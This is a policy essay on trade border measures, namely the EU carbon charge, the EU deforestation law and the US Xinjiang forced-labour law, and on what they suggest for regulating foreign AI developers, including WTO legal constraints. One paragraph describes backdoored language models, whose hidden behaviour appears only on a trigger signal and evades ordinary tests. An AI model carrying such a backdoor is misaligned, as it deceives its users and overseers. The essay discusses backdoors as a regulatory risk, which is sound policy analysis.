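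A records requirement is hard to apply to existing models because a developer can't lodge fingerprints for a training run that has already ended. The developer's next model may use the same base, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and so have the same gap in its records. The authority could require a new base model, which would be very expensive, or accept extra tests in place of the missing evidence. It could avoid much of this difficulty by applying the rule only to base models whose training began after a published date.

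The American procurement system is a poor model for how a company can get off an exclusion list. A council of agencies can receive a complaint from inside or outside government, review public and secret information, and recommend excluding a company. A senior official then decides whether to order the exclusion. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes the company's recourse after an order as limited.

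The first order under this system, against the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis, has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* shows that the public entry gives no specific grounds and refers only to information sent to Acronis. Other companies can't learn from a secret finding which practices they should change, though there may be good reasons to keep intelligence secret.

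Vague grounds could also expose careful developers to listing. Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* describes how the US government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute between the company and the Department of Defense over Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude. A government with broad listing powers could punish a developer for restrictions that another regulator would welcome. Defining the grounds in law and giving reasons for each listing would make such punishment harder.

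### How far the comparison with Xinjiang holds

The forced-labour presumption addresses cases where auditors can't get honest answers from workers. Some AI evidence depends much less on witnesses. A developer in Hangzhou could lodge fingerprints during training for an auditor in a third country to check, or let auditors work in its offices, as Anthropic has done with METR. A similar presumption for AI could therefore encourage honest developers to produce evidence, whereas an honest employer in Xinjiang has almost no credible way to prove that it doesn't use forced labour.

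The comparison is closer for weight security and incident reports, because auditors need staff to speak freely about what went wrong. An engineer who tells a foreign auditor about a theft might break their own country's secrecy laws. Governments could also forbid developers from handing over checkpoints or training data. The US government might object to Chinese inspectors studying an American company's training methods as strongly as China's would to the reverse.

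Some American politicians doubt that open records would be enough. In a letter reported in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, Senator Tom Cotton argued that Chinese open-weight models may contain backdoors and that audits provide only limited assurance. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular signal, so ordinary tests can easily miss it. This risk is a serious reason to keep untrusted models out of sensitive systems. But a developer can't prove that no signal would trigger harmful behaviour, so a presumption that required such proof would be a ban in practice.

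If records can show whether a developer met a requirement, such as testing its model before staff used it, and the developer refuses to share them, regulators could reasonably presume that it did not. Extending that presumption to every developer in a country would be justified only if the government there prevented credible audits, as China's does in Xinjiang.

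## Did production abroad change?

The case for copying any of these laws for AI depends partly on whether they changed how foreign factories, farms and mines operate. Import figures alone can't show this, because a fall in EU imports of high-carbon steel or US imports of Xinjiang cotton could have several causes.

The producer may have built a cleaner furnace, stopped clearing forest or stopped using forced workers. All of these count here as cleaner production, which is what the lawmakers wanted. The producer may instead have diverted its output, sending compliant goods to the strict market and the rest elsewhere. A trader may have transshipped the goods, routing them through a third country to hide their origin. Or a foreign government may have adopted a similar rule, which can reach even factories that export nothing.

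### A steel company with two plants

Suppose a foreign company has two steel plants, each making a million tonnes of hot-rolled coil a year. The clean plant emits 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of coil, and the dirty one emits 3.0. The company sells a million tonnes to the EU and a million at home, and at first each market gets half its coil from each plant.

Under the 2026 carbon charge, European importers owe about €50 on each tonne from the clean plant and €125 on each tonne from the dirty one, so the company starts supplying Europe only from the clean plant.

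| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean plant's sales to the EU (t) | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dirty plant's sales to the EU (t) | 500,000 | 0 |
| Emissions embedded in EU imports (t) | 2.5 million | 2.0 million |
| Carbon charge | €88 million | €50 million |
| The company's total emissions (t) | 5.0 million | 5.0 million |

The emissions embedded in EU imports fall by a fifth, the importers save €38 million a year, and every declaration is correct. But both plants run exactly as before, and the company's customers at home now get all the dirty steel. An AI developer could similarly offer a carefully tested model in one market and a less tested one in the others.

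### Early effects of the carbon charge

There is little direct evidence on the carbon charge, because importers have not yet had to pay it. Foreign producers may still have acted in advance, since a furnace lasts for decades and its owner has to plan for prices in the 2030s.

The most useful early evidence concerns Indian steel. The European Commission's *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) cites a study by Vriz, Cojoianu and colleagues, who combined individual companies' export data with estimates of their output and emissions. Companies with emissions near or below the EU average kept export volumes steady and raised prices by 2 to 3 percent. Prices at high-emission companies fell by around 9 percent, which would be about €39 on a tonne of coil that sells for €430. European buyers therefore seem to have begun favouring cleaner mills before they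 owed anything under the mechanism, but the study is not evidence that any mill cut its emissions.

Economists have to rely on models to estimate longer-term effects. In *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, Walczak, Huremović and Rungi (2025) divided the world economy into 44 industries in 32 countries, plus the rest of the world. In their model, each industry buys inputs from the others and emits greenhouse gases. They used trade data from 2018 and adjusted emissions to 2024 by assuming that countries with carbon prices had kept to their climate pledges. Then they added the EU charge and calculated how buyers everywhere would change their purchases.

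| Estimated change | Charge on roughly the current sectors | Charge on all sectors in EU emissions trading |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from making the EU's direct imports | −4.73% | −8.84% |
| The same, with emissions from earlier suppliers | −2.96% | −5.19% |
| Emissions of countries without a carbon market | −0.07% | −0.19% |

The reduction is smaller when earlier suppliers are included because EU buyers switch to goods the charge doesn't cover, which also require some carbon-intensive inputs. Versions of the paper differ in some figures and in their main scenario, so a figure quoted without its version and scenario can mislead.

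More than half of the fall in import emissions comes from EU buyers changing what they buy and from whom. Ukraine, South Africa, India, Russia and China lose sales of carbon-intensive goods, while Japan and South Korea gain some. The emissions of countries without a carbon market hardly change, partly because production for Europe is a small share of their total. So the small change doesn't prove that producers diverted their carbon-intensive goods elsewhere, but it does suggest that the charge has little influence on total emissions if other governments do nothing.

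The model assumes that foreign governments don't introduce carbon markets and foreign companies don't invest in cleaner technology, so it can't measure two important responses that the EU wants the charge to encourage. It also treats each industry in a country as a single representative company, so it can't show the switch between two steel plants described above. Its estimates for the current charge may be too high, because it applies the charge to whole sectors, such as all chemicals, when the real list covers only certain products.

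### Carbon prices in other countries

A foreign government can also respond by pricing carbon itself. Brazil passed a law creating a national carbon market in December 2024, and Türkiye did the same in July 2025. China extended its carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. The European Commission counted 80 carbon taxes and trading systems in 95 jurisdictions that year, covering about 28 percent of the world's emissions. It also listed Australia, Canada, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Brazil and Türkiye among those exploring or introducing their own border measures.

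The Commission says its charge contributed to this trend, which is plausible. The EU deducts carbon prices paid abroad from the charge, so a government that taxes its own steelmakers keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU.

That reason is weaker for a country that exports little to Europe. Suppose a country makes 100 million tonnes of steel, sells 5 million of them to the EU and introduces a carbon price that costs €10 per tonne of steel. Its steelmakers pay €1 billion a year, but the deduction saves European importers only €50 million. A government would be unlikely to impose the price on the whole industry for that saving alone. The reason is stronger for Türkiye, which is one of the largest exporters of the listed goods to the EU.

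China's decision is harder to attribute. Steel, cement and aluminium are all on the EU's list, which fits the Commission's account, but they are also obvious industries for a carbon market to cover after power stations. China had opened its market in 2021, before the EU adopted the charge. Walczak and colleagues cite an OECD figure of €7.27 a tonne for China's carbon price in 2023, about a tenth of the EU's 2026 price, and judge it too low for China to meet its climate pledge. The number of carbon prices is therefore a poor measure of how much they reduce emissions. The EU charge probably influenced the timing and design of some schemes, but nobody has shown how many governments would have acted without it.

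### Forest countries prepared before the law applied

The deforestation law has visibly affected foreign governments even though no company has had to comply yet. By February 2026, at least 25 producer countries were running more than 60 government initiatives linked to the law, according to a count by the nonprofit Forest Trends that the European Commission cites. Many of these initiatives also address wider problems, such as unclear land ownership.

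Several countries have built or expanded tracing systems:

- Ghana's cocoa system links farmers' registrations to export data, so a European buyer can get a report on where its beans came from.
- Thailand has one central database for all seven commodities.
- Argentina has a platform for tracing soy exports.
- Côte d'Ivoire has worked with the EU's research service on detailed maps of land use.
- Malaysia has revised its national standards for palm oil, rubber and timber to match the information the EU requires.

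The threat of losing European customers was probably one motive, but the EU and its member states also paid for much of the work. A tracing system does not by itself protect forests, and it may not reach every farm. Ethiopia has a system that traces coffee from farm to export, but researchers warned in 2026 that many Ethiopian exporters might fail to document their beans.

Nobody can yet measure how much the law shifts deforestation to goods for other buyers, but the market for those goods is certainly large enough to allow it. In 2017 the EU accounted for 16 percent of the deforestation tied to international trade, or 203,000 hectares (Zantow, 2026, *How the EU Deforestation Policy Could Reduce Forest Loss Around the World*). Other importers, of which China is the largest, accounted for the remaining 84 percent. Farmers also clear land to supply their own countries.

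A soy trader can send beans from old fields to Rotterdam and beans from newly cleared ones to Shanghai. Some exporters won't split their supply this way if Trase is right that full compliance is often cheaper for coffee companies that sell mainly to the EU.

### Direct imports from Xinjiang fell

The American forced-labour law has been in force since 2022, so there is more evidence of its effects. Greenfield, Sytsma and colleagues (2025) studied it for the research institute RAND in *Combating Forced Labor in Global Supply Chains*, using trade and supply-chain models and interviews with people affected by the law. The Department of Homeland Security, which enforces the law, funded the study. According to FreightWaves' *US imports high percentage of goods made with forced labor*, they estimated that the value of at-risk goods imported directly from China fell by about 12 percent on average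 after President Biden signed the law, and that prices may have risen by about 4 percent. If both figures are right, the quantity fell by about 15 percent.

The RAND researchers found that American businesses had stopped buying directly from suppliers in Xinjiang but were probably still exposed to the region through their suppliers' suppliers, especially for complicated products such as cars.

Research on cotton has found a similar pattern. Maystadt, Tsang and Van Biesebroeck (2026), in *Tracing Sanctions through the Value Chain*, found that the American ban on Xinjiang cotton reduced continuing Chinese exports of cotton goods to the United States by 19 percent. Some other export lines stopped altogether, which accounted for a further reduction of 4 percent. The fall was largest for the Chinese provinces that buy most from Xinjiang, which makes it more likely that the ban caused it. But American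 imports from third countries hardly varied with how much Chinese cotton those countries used, so factories in countries such as Vietnam apparently kept most of their American business even if they used Chinese cotton.

CSIS, a Washington research institute, looked for changes in companies' behaviour. Interviewing workers in Xinjiang wasn't safe, so its researchers used shipping records, market research, a survey of importers and Chinese companies' annual reports. They found several cases in which action against a particular company or product was followed by a change:

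- Vinyl flooring: US imports fell 48 percent year on year after customs officers began detaining shipments in March 2023. The industry stopped buying plastic directly from Xinjiang.
- Cars: a German carmaker reported that it had used parts from a newly listed Chinese supplier, and replaced them while the cars waited in port.
- Tomato paste: the BBC tests that exposed mislabelled "Italian" paste in European shops found no Chinese tomatoes in the Italian paste sold in the United States.

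A 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG found that 69 percent of companies checked their suppliers against the Entity List, but 68 percent looked no further than their first or second tier.

CSIS's report is sympathetic to the law. Laura Murphy, who co-wrote it, had led research for the Entity List at the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Wire China's *Has Trump Shelved the Uyghur Forced Labor Law*. Still, much of the report's evidence comes from companies that had no wish to praise the law. One large Chinese textile company said it had lost its entire international market because it was listed.

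Solar panels are the most-cited success. Xinjiang's share of the world's capacity for making solar-grade polysilicon fell from about 41 percent in 2021 to 24.8 percent by 2025, but its own capacity may still have grown. It would have if the world's capacity grew by more than 65 percent in that time, and Chinese companies were building new plants very quickly. The largest Chinese panel makers also diverted supply on a large scale by setting up separate production lines that use non-Chinese polysilicon for the United States. Meanwhile, Xinjiang's share of China's output of the cruder silicon used to make polysilicon rose to 53 percent.

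### Where the other goods went

Some goods that the United States stops go to another country. In the KPMG survey, 45 percent of companies with a stopped shipment had re-exported it, which American customs allows. The importer avoids losing the goods, and the Chinese supplier still makes the sale.

It is less clear whether producers have redirected large amounts of trade. *Redirected Risk* (Pockell-Wilson 2026), written for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, examined Australia and Japan, neither of which bans imports made with forced labour. It added up trade in product categories linked to Xinjiang and found that Australia imported $4.82 billion of high-risk goods from China in 2024 and Japan $6.71 billion. These totals include goods made without forced labour. American imports of Chinese aluminium fell after 2022, while those of Japan and Australia dipped in 2023 and then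 recovered to about their earlier level. They should have risen above that level if producers had redirected sales lost in America to these two countries, so the figures show only that both kept buying.

The European figures are also evidence against simple diversion. Maystadt and colleagues found that the EU's cotton imports from China fell significantly even though the EU had no ban. They ruled out lower prices as the cause, as well as efforts by European companies to protect their access to the American market. They thought the most likely explanation was that European companies feared for their reputations.

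More recent evidence suggests that some of the earlier progress has reversed. Oritain (2026), a company that tests where cotton grew, analyses about 1,000 garments from 40 brands each year. In 2025, 90 percent of the brands had at least one garment consistent with prohibited cotton, up from 64 percent the year before. This figure makes the problem sound worse than it is, because with about 25 garments per brand, 90 percent of brands would have at least one such garment even if the rate across all garments were 9 percent. Oritain sells this kind of testing and benefits when brands worry. But the rise after three years of decline is hard to dismiss, and Oritain found it in nearly every major manufacturing country.

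Chinese customs data raise a similar concern. Xinjiang's exports to the United States rose 273 percent, to $2.5 billion, in the first eight months of 2025, according to Channels TV's *Exports From China's Xinjiang To US Surge* (2025). The cause was unclear, and some of the goods may only have passed through Xinjiang or come from exporters registered there. American enforcement was weakening at the time. Michael Littenberg, a lawyer who advises importers, told The Wire China that customs officers may be stopping fewer goods because large companies have become better at complying. The cotton tests and the export figures make that explanation less convincing.

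Transshipment is the hardest outcome to measure, because a successful case looks like ordinary trade. Reisboard argues in *Trade Network Could Erode Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* that Chinese digital trade platforms make transshipment easier. The e-commerce company Alibaba runs logistics centres and customs-clearance software in several countries, and American investigators may not be able to see the records. Seven of the ten countries that take part in its trade platform or host its major centres have each had more than $1 million of goods detained under the Act. Many of them are large manufacturing countries, so this overlap shows an opportunity for transshipment but not how often it happens.

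### Forced labour in Xinjiang continued

Chinese state agencies carried out over 3 million labour transfers in 2023, significantly more than in 2022, according to government reports cited by CSIS. In January 2026, independent experts appointed by the United Nations warned of a persistent pattern of alleged state-imposed forced labour. Xinjiang still grew 6.165 million tonnes of cotton in 2025, about 92.8 percent of China's crop, as Textalks' *Xinjiang cotton is getting harder to avoid—and easier to mislabel* reported.

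The law imposed costs. In March 2025 Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary called American sanctions one of the biggest challenges to the region's development. A few companies operating in China said they had stopped taking transferred workers. But the Chinese government can absorb losses that would ruin a private company. The state conglomerate that runs parts of Xinjiang received cheaper loans, lower taxes and larger subsidies after the United States sanctioned it.

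The available figures do not show that fewer people are working under threat. CSIS considers it unfair to judge the law by whether forced labour has ended, since nobody says that laws against murder have failed because murders still happen. That is a good defence of the law's other aim, keeping tainted goods out of American shops, but it does not establish whether forced labour has declined. CSIS also notes that China has reduced some visible repression, such as checkpoints and mass detention, but many other pressures could have contributed to this.

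Foreign governments are adopting similar bans on goods made with forced labor. Canada and Mexico have them, the EU's applies from December 2027, and Malaysia has agreed by treaty to introduce one, according to Mondaq's *The Impacts of Forced Labor Prevention on US Trade Policy*. American pressure explains part of this. Morgan Lewis reported that the US government has proposed new tariffs linked to other countries' failure to ban such imports. A government that passes a ban to avoid a tariff may do little to enforce it.

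### Conditions that favoured change

There are too few cases for a statistical test, but four conditions recur in the cases where a border measure had more effect: a large market share, concentrated supply, easily obtained evidence and few alternative buyers.

A larger market share limits diversion. In the steel example, the clean plant could supply all of Europe's million tonnes. If the EU bought 1.5 million tonnes, half a million would have to come from the dirty plant, and the charge on them would be about €63 million a year. By 2034, when importers no longer get an adjustment for free allowances, the charge would be about €113 million at the same carbon price. The company would then have a strong reason to build a cleaner furnace. The United States took about 23 percent of the world's direct imports at risk of forced labour in 2021, but more than 90 percent for tomatoes, so its influence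 varies greatly between products.

Concentrated supply makes producers easier to check. Only three major companies make polysilicon outside China, and by mid-2025 all three had very likely stopped buying raw materials in China. Cotton is harder to check because it passes through far more farms, traders and mills. Nearly 74 percent of the deforestation linked to EU demand occurs in six countries, so good tracing systems in those six would cover most of that deforestation. But concentration can leave buyers dependent on the country they want to influence. China made 93.2 percent of the world's polysilicon in 2024, according to an estimate cited by Mayer Brown (2026), and its largest manufacturers can afford a separate production line for American customers. American subsidies helped create other suppliers, but the government has since decided to end the subsidies.

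Companies also changed more where evidence was easy to get. A carmaker can look up a supplier's name on the Entity List in minutes, while finding the quarry behind a solar panel requires records from seven stages of production. The American law seems to have changed where companies buy polysilicon but not where they buy the cruder silicon one stage earlier. Plastic from Xinjiang now often passes through commodity traders who reveal little about its origin. Evidence may become even harder to get, since Chinese rules issued in 2026 restrict gathering information about supply chains.

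Finally, a producer has less reason to change if somebody else will buy the same goods. Xinjiang's companies can sell to the rest of China and to countries without a ban. The fall in Europe's cotton imports suggests that customers' disapproval can reduce imports even without a law, though the 2025 cotton tests suggest this effect may not last. When the EU's ban begins, Xinjiang's exporters will face restrictions in two very large markets, which will make selling elsewhere harder than under the American law alone.

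## Trade law and retaliation

Exporters who lose sales to a border measure can ask their government to fight it. That government can bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members have agreed to limit their trade restrictions. The government can also put tariffs on unrelated goods until the other side gives way, as the United States has often threatened to do.

### Like products and the general exceptions

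The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's agreement on goods, has two rules against discrimination. Garg (2026) explains in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* that a government must treat all its trading partners equally (most-favoured-nation treatment). A government also must not favour domestic goods over imports (national treatment). The agreement also generally prohibits import bans, quotas, and tariffs above the ceilings each member has promised.

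The discrimination rules apply to "like" products. WTO judges look at the products' physical properties, uses and customs codes, and at whether consumers treat them as substitutes. Two identical steel coils are probably like products even if one came from a much dirtier furnace, though they might not be if buyers cared strongly about the difference. A regulation can distinguish between like products if it doesn't leave imports as a group worse off. The test for taxes is stricter, since an import may not bear a higher tax than a like domestic product.

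A measure that breaks one of these rules may still be lawful under the general exceptions in Article XX of the GATT. These allow measures necessary to protect public morals or human, animal or plant life, and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if the government also restricts its own producers or consumers. Only the exception for goods made by prisoners names a production process.

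The government must also apply the measure fairly. The opening words of Article XX prohibit "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail, as well as disguised restrictions on trade. Several well-known measures had a legitimate aim but failed this part of the test.

### Tuna, shrimp and seals

In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and fishing crews used to surround both with their nets. In 1990 the United States banned tuna from Mexico because its fleet killed dolphins at more than 1.25 times the American rate. A panel of trade judges ruled for Mexico in 1991, reasoning that the dolphin deaths did not affect tuna as a product and that the exceptions in trade law did not protect animals outside American territory. The panel also objected that Mexico's limit depended on how many dolphins American boats killed in the same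 period, so Mexican captains couldn't know it in advance.

Governments never adopted the report, so it was not binding, but many lawyers took it to mean that trade law forbade rules on production. Mexico later challenged the American "dolphin-safe" label. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest court, found the label's conditions stricter for the waters where Mexico fished than for other oceans where dolphins also died. The United States tightened the conditions for those other oceans in proportion to the risk, and won the dispute in 2018.

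The shrimp case changed the law much more. Shrimp nets drown sea turtles unless the nets have a turtle excluder device, a grid with an escape hatch. A 1989 American law banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect turtles, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that a government could make market access depend on how foreigners fish. Turtles were an exhaustible natural resource, and the species concerned migrated through American waters. The United States still lost, because of how it had applied the law.

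| | Original measure | Revised measure |
|---|---|---|
| What the exporting country needed | Essentially the same programme as the United States | A programme of comparable effectiveness |
| Boats with the device from a country that did not qualify | Could not export | Could export, shipment by shipment |
| Negotiations | A treaty with countries in the Americas | Serious talks with Asian countries too |
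| Time and help | Three years for Caribbean countries, four months for the complainants | Offers of technical help to any country that asked |
| Procedure | No hearing, written reasons or appeal | Advance notice, reasons and a chance to respond |

Malaysia also challenged the revised measure, arguing that the United States had to conclude a treaty before restricting imports. The Appellate Body disagreed in 2001. It required serious, good-faith negotiations but not an agreement, because requiring one would have given every exporting country a veto. An AI rule could likewise accept different testing methods that work equally well, and admit a careful developer from a country with weak laws.

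The judges did not decide whether a government may protect something with no link to its own territory. This is less of a problem for AI than for labour standards, because thieves who steal a model's weights in one country can use them against people in another.

The EU banned seal products in 2009 because many Europeans found commercial hunts cruel, but it exempted products from traditional Inuit hunts. In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban protected public morals but faulted the exemption. The exemption covered nearly all of Greenland's hunt but was of little use to Canadian Inuit, and the EU had done less to help them use it than it had for Greenland's Inuit. The EU kept the ban and tightened the exemption. A ban on goods made with forced labour could probably also rely on the public morals exception.

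### The palm-oil rulings

Two recent cases show how a defensible process rule can fail on its details. Biofuels count towards EU countries' targets for renewable energy in transport, but palm-oil biofuel will mostly stop counting by 2030 because planting more oil palms tends to push farming into forests. The EU classes a crop as high-risk if it is expanding quickly and more than 10 percent of the expansion is on carbon-rich land such as forest. The Commission put palm oil's share at 45 percent and soya's at 8 percent.

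Malaysia and Indonesia brought separate complaints against the EU's rule on palm oil. The panels, which reported in 2024 and 2025, accepted that environmental aims could justify such a rule, but they criticised the procedure for certifying low-risk palm oil and the EU's failure to review its data in time. A rule on AI would have a similar weakness if it set a computing-power threshold that nobody updated as training methods improved.

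The EU has not yet complied fully. In March 2026 Indonesia asked for permission to retaliate, and the EU objected, according to *EU STATEMENTS AS DELIVERED AT THE SPECIAL DSB MEETING, 19 MARCH 2026* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The Commission adopted amendments on 10 April. The European Parliament rejected them on 8 July, and later that month the EU was still considering what to do, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026).

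### Russia's complaint against the carbon charge

Russia began a WTO case against the EU's carbon charge in May 2025. It called the charge a restriction imposed "under the pretext of climate policy", S&P Global reported. Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns* lists the parts of the charge that Russia is challenging, including the method for calculating emissions, the default values and the verification requirements.

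The shrimp case suggests how a panel might judge challenges to the EU's carbon border charge. The charge takes account of a foreign plant's actual emissions, much as the revised shrimp measure admitted shrimp from boats that protected turtles, whatever their country. But a low-emission mill that can't find an accredited verifier has to pay as if its emissions were high, which resembles how the original shrimp measure treated boats that protected turtles. The shortage of verifiers is therefore a legal risk for the EU as well as an administrative problem.

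Russia also argues that the free allowances for European factories are an illegal export subsidy. Garg explains that an industry qualifies for them if a score based on its trade and emissions exceeds 0.2. Exports raise the score, so Russia says the EU is rewarding them. But imports also raise it, so an industry could qualify without exporting anything.

The EU refused consultations and blocked Russia's first request for a panel in July 2026. It could not block the second, because a repeated request automatically leads to a panel, as dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026) explains. The WTO set up the panel on 25 September. Thailand and 17 other members reserved the right to take part as third parties, Bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026) reported.

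The EU told other WTO members in July that the charge was "designed in a non-discriminatory and even-handed manner". But its main answer to Russia was that it had suspended its obligations towards Russia because of the war in Ukraine. If the panel accepts that defence, it may never rule on the charge itself, and India or China would have to bring its own case to get a ruling on it.

### Disputes without an appeal body

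The losing side in a WTO case can appeal to the Appellate Body, but that body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start selecting judges. It was the group's 102nd attempt, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, arguing that the judges had invented obligations the members never agreed to.

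A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a court that can't hear cases, and the ruling never takes effect. The EU did this in September 2025 after Indonesia won a case about biodiesel duties (Bahamas Trade Info, *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel*, 2025). Some members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

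Without a working Appellate Body, a government can more easily keep an unlawful AI rule, but a government with a lawful rule may win its case and still face tariffs from a country that ignores the result. Nobody can give a final answer to questions the Appellate Body left open, such as whether its reasoning about shrimp imports also applies to software.

### AI models as goods or services

A robot with a model inside it is a good, but a chatbot on a foreign server is almost certainly a service, which falls under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). WTO members have never settled how to classify a downloaded file, so open-weight models could fall under either the rules for goods or GATS.

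Under the GATS, most-favoured-nation treatment applies to nearly all services, while national treatment and the right to market access apply only in the sectors each member has agreed to open. The EU and the United States both made broad commitments on computer services in the 1990s. These probably cover AI, since the Appellate Body ruled in 2009 that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings included music sold online.

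The GATS test of likeness covers both services and their suppliers. A government could argue that a developer who tests its models is not like one who does not, but two chatbots that compete for the same customers would probably count as like services. The safer legal course is to apply the same rule to domestic and foreign developers and rely on an exception if a foreign company still complains.

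The exceptions cover human life and health, public morals, public order and safety, but not natural resources. Judges normally ask whether the measure is necessary, or whether a less restrictive one would work as well. The answer could differ between AI development standards. A foreign developer that did not test its model before its staff used it could argue that the regulator can test the finished model instead. That argument wouldn't work against a standard for weight security, because testing the finished model can't show whether its weights were kept secure.

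The leading case on exceptions for online services is Antigua's challenge to American laws that stopped its websites from taking bets from Americans. In 2005 the Appellate Body found that a total ban amounted to a quota of zero, which broke the American commitment on market access. It accepted that the laws protected public morals, but the United States still lost because it had not shown that the same laws stopped American companies from taking remote bets on horse races. An AI law that exempted a favored domestic company would be vulnerable in the same way.

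### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

For 28 years, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, a category that includes software downloads and cloud services. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reported that the ban expired on 30 March 2026, after a ministerial conference in Cameroon ended without agreement. The American government says that 164 members accepted an extension to the end of 2030 and that Brazil and Turkey blocked it (USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026)). The WTO's General Council met in October but did not restore the ban, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

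Sixty-six members with about 70 percent of world trade are going ahead with their own e-commerce agreement, which keeps the ban among them (PwC 2026). The EU is one of them, but the United States is not. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) considers immediate duties unlikely elsewhere because they would be hard to collect. For example, an open-weight model is usually free, so a duty set as a percentage of its price would raise nothing.

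The end of the ban matters only for a government that wants to copy the carbon charge by taxing foreign models at the border. The ban never stopped governments from setting safety conditions for a model or keeping it off the market.

### Treaty clauses on source code

Some trade agreements forbid governments from demanding a program's source code before the program can be sold. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars such demands as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use, and also protects algorithms "expressed in that source code". The Trans-Pacific trade agreement, CPTPP, has a narrower clause that covers mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The EU has similar clauses with Britain and Japan, but no such treaty with the United States or China, where the leading AI developers are.

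These clauses contain exceptions for regulators. Under the North American agreement, a regulator can require a company to hand over source code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination" or enforcement action, if the regulator protects the code from disclosure. A regulator could probably use this exception to audit a developer it suspected of lying. It is less clear whether it could demand code from every developer as a routine step before sale. The EU's agreement with Britain would suit an AI rule better, because it expressly allows its general and security exceptions to cover certification procedures.

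No tribunal has decided how these clauses apply to AI models.

| Evidence | Probably source code? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training program and data-filtering software | Yes | Programmers wrote them |
| Model weights | No | A training run produced them, and they are numbers rather than instructions |
| Training data, test results and access logs | No | They are records |
| Fingerprints of the code | No | Nobody can recover the code from them |

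The North American clause protects only algorithms that the source code expresses. A model's weights seem to fall outside it, because the program that runs the model usually loads them from a separate file, though a developer could argue that the weights are an algorithm because they determine each answer. Most of the evidence for the four AI development standards therefore seems to fall outside these clauses. Re-running part of the training could conflict with them, because the auditor needs the training program. A regulator could reduce the conflict by having a trusted third party do this on the developer's premises and report only whether the results matched.

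### The security exception

The GATT and the GATS both let a government take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. This security exception covers only certain situations, such as supplying the armed forces, or a war or other emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each government alone decides when the exception applies.

WTO panels have reached different conclusions about national security defences of trade restrictions. In a 2019 case about Russia blocking Ukrainian goods in transit, the panel decided for itself that an emergency existed, then gave Russia wide discretion over its response. In 2022, other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no emergency serious enough to justify them. The United States appealed, so those rulings never took effect.

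The security exception fits restrictions on a hostile country's AI models better than it fits a development standard. A government could plausibly cite an emergency when it bars models from a country that is attacking its computer networks. It would have trouble citing an emergency to justify a testing rule that also covers Canada and Japan, so it would need to rely on the general exceptions.

### Objections from exporting countries

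Most governments that dislike the EU's laws have complained without suing. In February 2025, Indonesia, Russia, Brazil, the United States and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines warned at a WTO meeting on the palm-oil ruling that European environmental measures could become trade barriers (Agence Europe, *Several WTO members criticise EU environmental measures that affect trade*). S&P Global reported that China had raised concerns about the carbon charge at the WTO but had filed no case by May 2025.

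American officials object mainly to the paperwork and to what they see as discrimination. In October 2026 the US government began examining whether the carbon charge and the plans to extend it harmed American producers (Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*). Brazil has called the deforestation law punitive and unilateral, partly because it penalises clearing that Brazilian law permits. India complains that the carbon charge makes a country with low emissions per person pay for a problem that richer countries largely caused.

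The EU has made concessions to several of these countries. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it promised to work on making the carbon charge more flexible, citing American concerns about smaller companies. It also recognised that American production of the goods covered by the deforestation law posed a negligible risk, and promised to address exporters' concerns. The United States in turn set a 15 percent ceiling on its tariffs for most European goods.

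These were promises to work on problems, and the two governments soon disagreed about what the promises required. In August 2026 the United States said the EU had still not fulfilled them and threatened action over its environmental and human rights rules (Wälde 2026, *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules*). The main changes to both laws since 2025, such as the 50-tonne exemption, help importers whatever country they buy from. This is also legally safer, since an exemption for American steel alone would violate most-favoured-nation treatment.

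In the trade deal it concluded with the EU in January 2026, India obtained a promise that any flexibility the EU gives another country under the carbon charge will extend to India. The EU's agreement with Brazil and its neighbours in the Mercosur bloc lets a Mercosur country seek compensation if a new EU measure cancels out the benefits it expected from the deal. Both deals suggest that large exporters can get concessions in return for tolerating a process rule. Smaller exporters have less to offer and usually have to accept the rule as written.

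### The cost to poorer exporters

The equity argument against the carbon charge is that it applies the same price to everyone, regardless of past emissions, and that the EU keeps the revenue. The EU's 27 countries have emitted roughly a sixth of all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. India has emitted less than a twentieth, though it has more than three times as many people. Under the climate treaties, rich countries are expected to do more because of such differences.

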